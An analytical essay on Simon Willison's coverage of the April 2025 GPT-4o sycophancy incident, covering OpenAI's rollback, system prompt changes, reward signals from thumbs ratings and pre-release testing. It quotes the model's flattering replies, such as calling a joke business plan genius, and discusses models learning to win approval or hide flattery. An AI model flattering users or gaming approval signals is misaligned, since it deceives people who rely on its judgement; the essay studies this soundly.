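# Simon Willison on the April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy incident

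## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025 and how Willison covered it

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model. The updated model flattered people, praising school papers, outlines and joke business plans in much the same terms. Users posted many examples on social media, and within days OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company then published a brief explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

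Simon Willison, an independent software developer who co-created the widely used web framework Django, followed the episode as it happened. He has kept a blog since 2002 and now writes there mostly about language models and the tools people build on them. He reports that he takes no money from companies that sell such models, except that OpenAI later paid for his time when he attended a preview of GPT-5. He often gets early access and free credits from OpenAI and its competitors.

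Willison wrote only briefly about the update, nearly all of it in three link posts, which are short comments on pages a blogger recommends. *My approach to running a link blog* (Willison, 2024) describes his link blog as a log of things he has found, half public bookmark and half commentary. He quotes freely, credits whoever made the page, and tries to add enough that someone who reads both gets more than from the original alone. By December 2024 he had published 7,607 of these posts. Two of the three on GPT-4o comment on OpenAI's explanations. The other links to a page Willison made himself, which compares two sets of instructions that someone else had extracted from ChatGPT. The three posts are same-day reactions rather than an investigation.

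### Sycophancy, prompts and weights

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. Willison defines it as "When AI models only tell you what you want to hear" on *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, the page that collects his writing on the subject. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described it more narrowly, as models putting agreement with the user ahead of accurate information. That fits a chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. It fits the April update less well, because many of the replies that people shared were praise for an idea or a draft, and such praise may contain no factual claim. These replies lack honest judgement, and a user can't learn whether a draft is good from a model that praises every draft.

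OpenAI tried to fix the problem in both the system prompt and the model weights, and the difference matters for Willison's coverage. The system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, and the operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. In *Friday, 2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) marvelled that "a few GBs of floating point numbers" could summarise articles and write simple code, though he was describing an unrelated model small enough to run on his laptop. Changing the weights takes training, and undoing the change takes a rollback, which means putting an older version back into service.

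A chatbot gets much of its manner from post-training, which follows the training of a base model. Developers show the base model examples of good answers, then have it write its own, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In its long explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's arrival in ChatGPT a year earlier, each involving new post-training. The GPT-4o that people used in April 2025 was therefore a different model, at least in its manner, from the May 2024 version of the same name.

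Willison had known the word "sycophancy" for two years by April 2025. On 5 April 2023 he posted a passage by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, who took the term from earlier work by Perez and colleagues and applied it to a model that "answers subjective questions in a way that flatters their user's stated beliefs". Two days later, in an essay on ChatGPT's habit of stating falsehoods, Willison named it as one of his two favourite new pieces of AI vocabulary. He added that this kind of behaviour was a bug that nobody had found a reliable way to fix. In May 2024 he reported that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had identified millions of features (internal patterns that match recognisable concepts) inside Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled one of them "sycophantic praise".

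These were passing mentions, and Willison drew no forecast from either. Bowman's passage is about a model repeating a user's stated opinions back to them, while the Anthropic feature is closer to what ChatGPT users would encounter in 2025. Willison called sycophancy a bug in 2023, and he used the word again in 2025 when he described the GPT-4o episode as a bug in ChatGPT's personality.

### The timeline

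OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that day that it had "improved both intelligence and personality" (reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores, saying the gains were hard to quantify. The three-sentence entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing of what the model saves to memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were meant to make the model more proactive and better at steering conversations somewhere useful.

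Terse announcements were nothing new. A month earlier Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, had grumbled that OpenAI described what looked like a significant upgrade in a single tweet. (The release notes now hold a much fuller entry for that March update.)

People immediately complained about the April version. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), Altman replied on 25 April to someone who found the model "very yes-man like", agreed, and said he would fix it. That Sunday, he called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The table lists OpenAI's steps alongside Willison's posts, dated in California time.

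| Date in California | OpenAI | Willison |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Starts releasing the update | |
| Friday 25 April | Completes the release; Altman announces it and answers a first complaint | |
| Sunday 27 April | Altman concedes the fault in public; late that night the company changes the system prompt | 8:24 pm: quotes Altman without comment (blog date 28 April) |
| Monday 28 April | Starts the rollback, which takes about 24 hours | 7:31 pm: compares the old and new system prompts (blog date 29 April) |
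| Tuesday 29 April | Altman announces the rollback; OpenAI publishes its first explanation | 8:49 pm: comments on that explanation (blog date 30 April) |
| Friday 2 May | Publishes its long postmortem | 9:57 am: comments on the postmortem (blog date 2 May) |

The dates on Willison's blog make him seem a day late three times because the blog uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of California in spring. *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”* gives the time of the Altman quotation as 3:24 am on 28 April, when it was still Sunday evening in San Francisco. Willison's comment on OpenAI's first explanation also appeared on the evening of the day OpenAI published it.

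Willison published his comparison of the system prompts on the evening of Monday 28 April, before Altman announced the rollback. He knew about the new prompt because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had described it that day as the company's first fix. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports Altman's announcement on 29 April that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users but still under way for paying ones. When Willison published, OpenAI had not yet said publicly that it was also replacing the model, which partly explains why he looked for the fault in the prompt.

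The sources disagree on when OpenAI published its first explanation. Goldman, writing on 1 May, put it on the morning of 30 April, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) puts it late on 29 April. Willison's timestamp shows that he commented on the page on the evening of 29 April, so the earlier date is correct.

Some of the sycophancy may have predated the late April update. In the post that Willison quoted, Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", but OpenAI's two explanations cover only the late April one, and the rollback removed only that one. Altman may have been speaking loosely. If he meant it literally, the rollback returned users to a model that was already sycophantic, though less so.

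### The business idea

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) used a Reddit post to show how bad the flattery had become. The user had given ChatGPT a deliberately absurd business plan, to sell literal "shit on a stick", and said in the post's title that ChatGPT called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it.

Willison reprinted three paragraphs of the reply, which open with "Honestly? This is absolutely brilliant". ChatGPT called the product "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and said it fit the current mood of irony and rebellion. It then praised the user's incredible instinct in thinking through production, safety and marketing, and called one proposed product name, "Personalized Piles", "pure genius". By the end, it had told the user that the business sells a feeling rather than excrement.

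Willison surely liked the example partly because it is funny, and he used it again that summer in a conference talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*. It is also a good test because nobody could argue that the plan deserved praise, as a reader might with a middling one, yet the reply reads like a pitch to investors. The detail makes the reply worse, because the model found merit in each part of the plan and so appeared to assess it without doing so.

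The example is limited as evidence because it is one conversation, which a user picked for its comic effect, and it includes no run of the same prompt on the earlier GPT-4o for comparison. The $30,000 figure comes from the Reddit title; the paragraphs Willison reprinted contain only praise. The example is believable as more than a fluke because other people were getting the same kind of praise for ordinary requests. Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and read that her material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admitted that she enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. The Star described a Reddit user whose draft of a school paper got the response "Bro. This is incredible", and reported that people got heaps of praise even when they worded their prompts to sound unintelligent.

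### OpenAI's first explanation

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI announced that it had rolled back the update because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. To shape that personality, the company starts from its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, and also uses feedback such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which made the model's answers supportive but disingenuous.

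OpenAI's post covers the remedies at greater length than the diagnosis. OpenAI said it would adjust its training methods and system prompts to steer away from sycophancy, strengthen its safeguards for honesty, let more users test a model before release, and widen its evaluations. It would also give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collected feedback. Much of the post is about user choice. OpenAI argued that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, so it would offer several and give users new ways to correct the model during a conversation. That is a reasonable product plan but an odd answer to this complaint. People objected that they could no longer tell whether ChatGPT's praise meant anything, not that its manner didn't suit their taste, and a choice of personalities does not help with that unless all of them are honest.

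Willison called OpenAI's 29 April post "relatively thin". He did not list what was missing, but he probably wanted a detailed account of how the company builds and tests its updates, which he later praised in its second attempt. In the first post, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback without saying what it had changed in the way it used feedback, and it did not explain how its own staff had missed a fault that users noticed within a day. It listed system prompts among the things it intended to refine, but did not mention that it had already rewritten one on Sunday night. Willison noted that the company had not confirmed whether the new prompt was part of the fix, and said he had decided to believe it was because OpenAI had not denied it. He was right that the prompt was part of the fix, as it served as a stopgap, but he later corrected his bolder claim from the evening before that the old prompt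 had caused the flattery.

Yet he thought the post's existence "more notable than the content itself". OpenAI had published a statement about its chatbot's tone on its official news site, where it announces products. Several journalists had already contacted Willison for stories about the problem, and he took the statement as a sign of how big the story had become. OpenAI's earlier practice supports his view. In August 2024 it described a GPT-4o update in its release notes with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and explained that it was still researching how to measure and describe changes in a model's behaviour. Eight months later, OpenAI had to describe such a change after the public had already noticed it.

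Three days after that first post, Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that he was "delighted" with OpenAI's second account, which reminded him of a good postmortem on a service outage.

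## The system prompt comparison and its correction

OpenAI's second account also undercut one of Willison's own claims. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, from the Monday evening, Willison (2025) had blamed the flattery on the old system prompt, but OpenAI now blamed changes in training.

Willison had started from Aidan McLaughlin's post on X about the first fix for GPT-4o's "glazing/sycophancy" (glazing is slang for gushing praise). McLaughlin wrote that OpenAI had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Willison asked whether anyone had copies of the system message, also called a system prompt, from before and after the fix. A pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator had both, and Willison pasted them into a page on the code-sharing site GitHub to get a diff, which marks the differences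 between two texts.

In the old version, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on, to try to "match the user's vibe", and to converse naturally and show genuine curiosity. Willison introduced this passage as part of the "system prompt that caused the sycophancy" and joked that everything in AI comes down to vibes. In the new version, OpenAI told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

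That was reasonable to believe on Monday evening, because an OpenAI employee had just blamed the system message, the new one explicitly banned flattery, and the rollback was not yet public. The explanation is also plausible, because people who share a business idea are often excited about it, and a model that matches their excitement will sound as if it endorses the idea.

But McLaughlin does not mention the vibe sentence in the words Willison quoted. Willison picked it out himself, and the old passage contains no instruction to praise the user. The explanation also fits badly with The Star's report that people got a lot of praise even when they made their prompts sound unintelligent. A model copying their tone would presumably have sounded less impressed.

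### The correction

The next evening Willison claimed only that OpenAI had removed the vibe sentence as part of the fix. He believed this "in the absence of a denial", but a day's silence from a company is weak evidence. On 2 May, quoting OpenAI, he described the prompt change as "a temporary fix", but did not mention that he had called the old prompt the cause.

Willison corrected his explanation in an undated update to the original post. According to the update, OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase "wasn't the cause of the bug", and other observers had reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. He left his original sentence above the correction, so anyone who stops reading before the update still gets the wrong explanation.

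The source of OpenAI's confirmation is hard to identify. It is most likely the postmortem of 2 May, in which OpenAI wrote that it had changed the prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" and attributed the fault to a combination of training changes. The postmortem does not mention the vibe sentence or McLaughlin's remark about the system message. Willison's update is firmer than the postmortem, in which OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each training change "may have played a part".

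McLaughlin's remark and the postmortem may both be true. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the incident by four former US government technologists, lists both explanations without reconciling them, and says sycophancy results from several interacting parts, including training data and the framing of prompts. The old system message could have been harmful only when combined with the new weights. Or McLaughlin, who posted on the Monday while OpenAI was still responding to the problem, may have been wrong.

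### Older and newer copies of the prompt

People had been collecting ChatGPT's prompts for months, so it is possible to check how old the vibe sentence was. The copies are unofficial, and a model may reproduce its instructions inaccurately or OpenAI may give different users different text. The earliest copy here is Willison's own, which he posted on GitHub as simonw (2024). *ChatGPT_4o_04-25-2025.txt* (pliny, 2025), from the week of the update, has a timestamp from the evening of 25 April, three days before Willison drew attention to the wording. The same collector had earlier saved the prompt for two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025). *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02* (SokolskyNikita, 2025) contains a later prompt for one of them. Some caution is also needed because these later copies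 survive on mirror sites, whereas Willison's is an original posting.

| Date | Model | Instruction about tone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | ChatGPT (model not named) | None |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | Match the user's vibe |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Match the user's vibe |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Match the user's vibe |
| 28 April 2025 (Willison's comparison) | GPT-4o | Be direct and avoid flattery |
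| 2 June 2025 | o3 | Match the user's vibe |

If the copies are accurate, OpenAI added the sentence between mid-October 2024 and late March 2025, at least four weeks before the April update. If Willison had checked his own copy, it would have misled him, because the sentence looks new to anyone who compares October with April.

OpenAI edited the passage between 27 March and 25 April. In March, it instructed the model to ask relevant questions and, where natural, make some casual conversation. By 25 April, the company told the model to ask a single, very simple follow-up question instead. This change seems unlikely to have made the model call a joke business plan genius.

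The vibe sentence was still in o3's prompt five weeks after OpenAI had removed it from GPT-4o's, alongside the line "The satisfaction of this user is very very important to OpenAI". If OpenAI had decided that the vibe sentence was dangerous in itself, it would presumably have removed it from both prompts.

These dates rule out the simplest version of Willison's claim, that the model began to flatter people because OpenAI added a bad sentence in late April. The sentence may still have made the new weights behave worse. It may also have contributed to any milder sycophancy before the update, since it was in place by late March and Altman had complained about the last couple of updates.

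### What a comparison of prompts can show

Willison's prompt comparison clearly showed what OpenAI changed in the text, but it covered the wrong days for finding the cause. The complaints began on 25 April, when ChatGPT had new weights and the vibe sentence was already weeks old. Willison compared the prompts from before and after Sunday night, when OpenAI was trying to contain the problem. An instruction against flattery can suppress a habit that a model acquired in training, so the wording of the fix is weak evidence of where the habit came from.

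Two days after the postmortem, Nathan Lambert, who covers how companies train language models, wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had updated "the model itself and not just the system prompt", and that most of the intended improvements in the new weights concerned personality. A leaked prompt does not show changes to the weights. The model's name did not distinguish the versions either, because OpenAI called both GPT-4o, so Lambert had to make up the label "GPT-4o-new" to discuss the one it withdrew.

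Separating the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt would require putting the same questions to the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts. If the new weights flattered people under both prompts and the old weights under neither, the prompt change would not be the cause. OpenAI could have tested all four combinations, but it reported no such test in the postmortem. Ordinary ChatGPT users can't run this test because they get whichever combination the company is serving that day.

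Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that telling a model not to be sycophantic would solve the problem. He told Goldman that the model might instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". That could leave people worse off, because they can at least discount absurd praise. OpenAI published no measurements of how well the new prompt worked or what kind of flattery remained.

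### The June talk and Grok

In a June 2025 conference talk, Willison presented the prompt change as a patch, though he had earlier treated it as a clue to the cause. He called the episode the best bug of the year and was amazed that the patch was in plain English: "The cure to sycophancy is you tell the bot, don't be sycophantic." "Cure" is too strong, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have gone on to replace the model if the instruction had been enough.

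Willison then turned to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had recently brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. He concluded, "Tinkering with your system prompt is a very risky thing." Grok is a better example of that risk than GPT-4o, because OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's problem to training and the prompt edit was part of the fix.

A month later Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler, and Willison again looked for the cause in a prompt. His "best guess" was a pair of instructions xAI had published, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison records in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that xAI then blamed different instructions, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That line was missing from the prompts xAI had published.

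Willison also added an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt update when a similar change would not make other companies' models racist. Willison called the point astute. He had hedged this time, but he had still made much the same mistake as in April by looking for the fault in the text he could see.

### Publishing system prompts

Willison ended his April post by wishing that OpenAI would follow Anthropic and publish its system prompts "so tricks like this weren't necessary". An official, dated archive would have saved him from asking for leaks. It would also have let him find out in minutes that the vibe sentence was weeks older than the update, which would have given him good reason to look for another cause.

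Lambert would rather have a document like OpenAI's Model Spec than the details of a prompt. He argues that developers often refine a prompt until it passes a set of tests, so its wording reveals less about their aims than a description of the behaviour they are testing for would. He quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who describes writing the tests first and then finding a prompt that passes them.

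The April incident partly supports each of them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so critics could hold the company to its own standard. But the Model Spec didn't show which instructions OpenAI was giving ChatGPT that week.

A year later, OpenAI still had not published its system prompts as Willison had wished. In late April 2026 he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and he used it to write detailed notes on how the prompt had changed between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The archive did not cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so in October 2025 he had to intercept that tool's prompt to read it.

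OpenAI does roughly the opposite. It publishes the instructions for Codex, its programming tool, and in April 2026 Willison quoted one of them for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". For ChatGPT, people still depended on leaks. Willison said in July 2025 that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to prevent them, although SokolskyNikita's copy of the o3 prompt from June 2025 tells the model not to share any part of it word for word. In August 2025 he found that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt to the ones written by developers who paid to use GPT-5 in their own software, and he asked the company to document it.

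Willison's 2026 remark leaves out xAI, which had been publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025. He may have discounted them because a line was missing from them in July. He had blamed that gap on xAI updating the collection by hand, and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. When xAI changed Grok's instructions again that month, it posted the changes, and Willison could link to the exact line it had added.

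## How user feedback shaped the model and why it was released

In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI blamed the flattery mainly on how it had trained the updated model. During reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The choice of signals and the weight OpenAI gives each one shape how the model behaves.

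For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measures.

### A worked example

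A model can learn to flatter people even if the primary signal, which favours honesty, stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak draft. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, an answer's total score is (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs.

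| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours flattery over honesty once the weight on thumbs feedback exceeds 0.375. The flattering answer scores 0.3 lower on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs, so the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. If the flattering answer scored only 0.1 lower on the primary signal, as it might on a question of taste, the threshold would fall to about 0.17. A developer could therefore pick a weight that does no harm to answers in mathematics and still end up with a model that overpraises people's poems.

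The same arithmetic helps explain OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually". Suppose OpenAI had added two new signals that both scored these answers the way thumbs ratings do, each with a weight of 0.2. The honest answer would win with either signal alone, but with both, their combined weight would be 0.4 and the flattering answer would win by 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI's other changes involved memory and fresher data and may not have been reward signals, but small changes can add up in a similar way. OpenAI published no scores or weights, and its real formula may be more complicated than a weighted average.

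### Was the use of thumbs data new?

Willison was surprised that this was apparently the first time OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "to influence the model in this way", since it had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI had said that it normally uses such ratings to shape its models. OpenAI's release notes for August 2024 contain an older hint. They mention experiments with "new research methods based on user feedback", but don't mention thumbs or rewards.

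These statements are compatible if OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other way, such as to pick training examples, and only now made them a separate reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, also thought the reward was new, and added that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. So Willison was probably right if "in this way" means as a direct reward, but he would be wrong if he meant that thumbs data had never influenced training.

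Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that GPT-4o had then learned too well how to get high scores from it. He also wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but a thumbs-up may reflect little more than delight. Thumbs data always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when that person also judges the answer.

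### An experiment at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Meta engineers with a very similar reward, based on the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The engineers trained a predictor of hearts on a million examples, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the predictor's weight in the reward. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

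Han and colleagues then assigned users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Users left hearts 9.7% more often at the lower weight and 28% more often at the higher one than they did with the version trained without hearts. The model's tone became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. When the team pushed the reward too far, the model began to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

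Only the weight on user feedback changed between versions in the experiment, so it isolates the step that OpenAI only described. It also shows that a modest weight is enough to change a model's manner. However, the experiment used hearts rather than thumbs-up ratings, and the bubbly tone it produced is not necessarily dishonest.

Two later studies give reasons not to blame human preferences in general for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections in which people had chosen between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and in most comparisons the two answers were equally or almost equally agreeable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared open models at successive stages of training and found that validation of the user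 rose sharply when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, while later preference training added little.

Neither study used ChatGPT's thumbs data, but one result in the first fits Schulman's suspicion. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points. Annotators recruited in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answers, by 2.3 points.

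### ChatGPT memory

Willison also wrote on 2 May that he had been "very suspicious" of ChatGPT memory, the feature that lets past conversations influence new ones. He thought it might be part of the problem, "though not definitively the cause". OpenAI had written that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The timing is evidence against memory being the main cause. On 10 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI extended the feature to cover all past chats, but only for paying users. Free users got the flattering model in April but did not get the extended memory until June. Memory may still have contributed, partly because the April update also changed when the model saved memories.

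Three weeks later, in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), Willison objected mainly that the feature takes away users' control of the context, the text a model is given when it answers. When he asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, it added a "Half Moon Bay" sign to the background because its memory included where he lived. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the answer. With the older form of memory, he could read and delete the model's notes. The new version kept a long summary of his past conversations and added it to every new chat.

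The loss of control also matters for sycophancy, though that is not the post's subject. Someone who gets gushing praise can't easily tell whether it comes from the model or from a summary of what they have liked before. Willison asked for memory limited to a single project, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

The evidence for his suspicion has since grown stronger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. They wrote their questions to tempt models into agreeing, so the effect in ordinary chats could be smaller, and the experiment does not show what memory did in April 2025. Still, placing a profile before the question resembles what Willison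 described, and the effect is an average across many models rather than the result of a few odd cases.

### The tests before release

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In A/B tests, it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Expert staff also talked at length with the model and judged how it behaved, a process OpenAI informally calls vibe checks. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

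The offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some expert staff said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could settle the matter, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Willison thought OpenAI's "biggest miss" was that it trusted the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He was right, and the case is stronger than he made it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs data and then judged it partly on thumbs data. The A/B test was a poor check on that part of the training because a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on it. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their predictor's scores and the actual change in hearts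 across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They recommended using the predictor to screen new releases, but only alongside other checks, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone.

Lambert was more sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimated that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that models often feel slightly odd to testers. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and holding back a model with good scores because of a hunch feels risky. He also raised the possibility that the new GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. This explains why the decision was hard, but the testers were the only people in the process whose job was to notice faults nobody had thought to measure, and OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight.

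### HH and GG

Seven months later, The New York Times published a fuller account of the decision, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the April update and narrowed them to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

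The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran its vibe check and said HH felt off. HH did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, which supports Willison's reading of the postmortem.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Perhaps OpenAI counted the channel as general discussion rather than formal testing. If the employees are right, the testers had more than a vague feeling, and the decision to release looks worse than it does in the postmortem.

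After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a company could move from short-term ratings to retention and still reward flattery. One of the measures on which HH won was whether people came back the next day. At Meta, new users who gave a larger share of thumbs-up ratings on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

Lambert wrote in May 2025 that the people who train models' behaviour did not have retention "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team by April 2025. Both can be true, because a company can end up with a model that maximises retention without training it to do so. If the company builds many versions and releases the one people return to most, that selection has some of the same effect as a reward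 signal.

The rollback restored GG, the version from late March. OpenAI described the restored model as "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Altman had complained about. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So Altman apparently did mean more than one update when he referred to "the last couple of" them, and the rollback reduced the sycophancy without ending it.

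### A harsher reading of the postmortem

Willison called OpenAI's new precautions sensible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much less forgiving in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, though he too thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. He called the release decision a "five-alarm fire" and was stunned that bad behaviour was not already a reason to stop a launch. He wanted the vibe checkers to have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to release a model over their objections would have to persuade them first. He also wanted a test for everything in the Model Spec, because a sycophancy test would miss other problems.

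Testers with a veto would sometimes block a model only because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI has not published how often their doubts turn out to be justified. Mowshowitz also proposed a milder rule, that OpenAI should at least find out why a model feels off before releasing it. That would probably have been enough in April, because the testers' complaint was specific and OpenAI could have confirmed it in an afternoon by testing the model on a few dozen bad business plans.

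Mowshowitz's best criticism concerns the reward signal. He would use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to assess a model, not to train it. OpenAI promised better tests and more attention to its testers, but its postmortem included no promise to stop using the ratings as a reward. Willison was surprised that the signal was new, but did not ask whether OpenAI should keep it. That question matters more than the release procedure, because a company that keeps rewarding approval will have to keep catching the sycophancy this produces.

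### What OpenAI did about its promises

Willison highlighted two of OpenAI's promises. One was to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, which he greeted with "finally going to get release notes!" The other was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about release notes. On 12 May 2025 it recorded a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions for making images, a kind of detail it used to leave out. But on 6 June it announced that it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, deployed less than a week before, and the notes have no entry for that deployment. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI posted on social media that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", according to text reproduced in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. The model release notes don't include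 that change either. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking before it answers, and accidentally did the same to a setting meant for longer thinking. It recorded this on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

The entries have improved. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI described five changes to the tone or style of its default models, including one to cut teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". It had also promised to explain the known limitations of such updates, but none of the five entries mentions a limitation in how the model behaves.

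The promise about blocking launches is harder to check, because OpenAI publishes no release note for a model it holds back. OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in August 2025, describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the last GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers showed less sycophancy from the standard model than from GPT-4o. It was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

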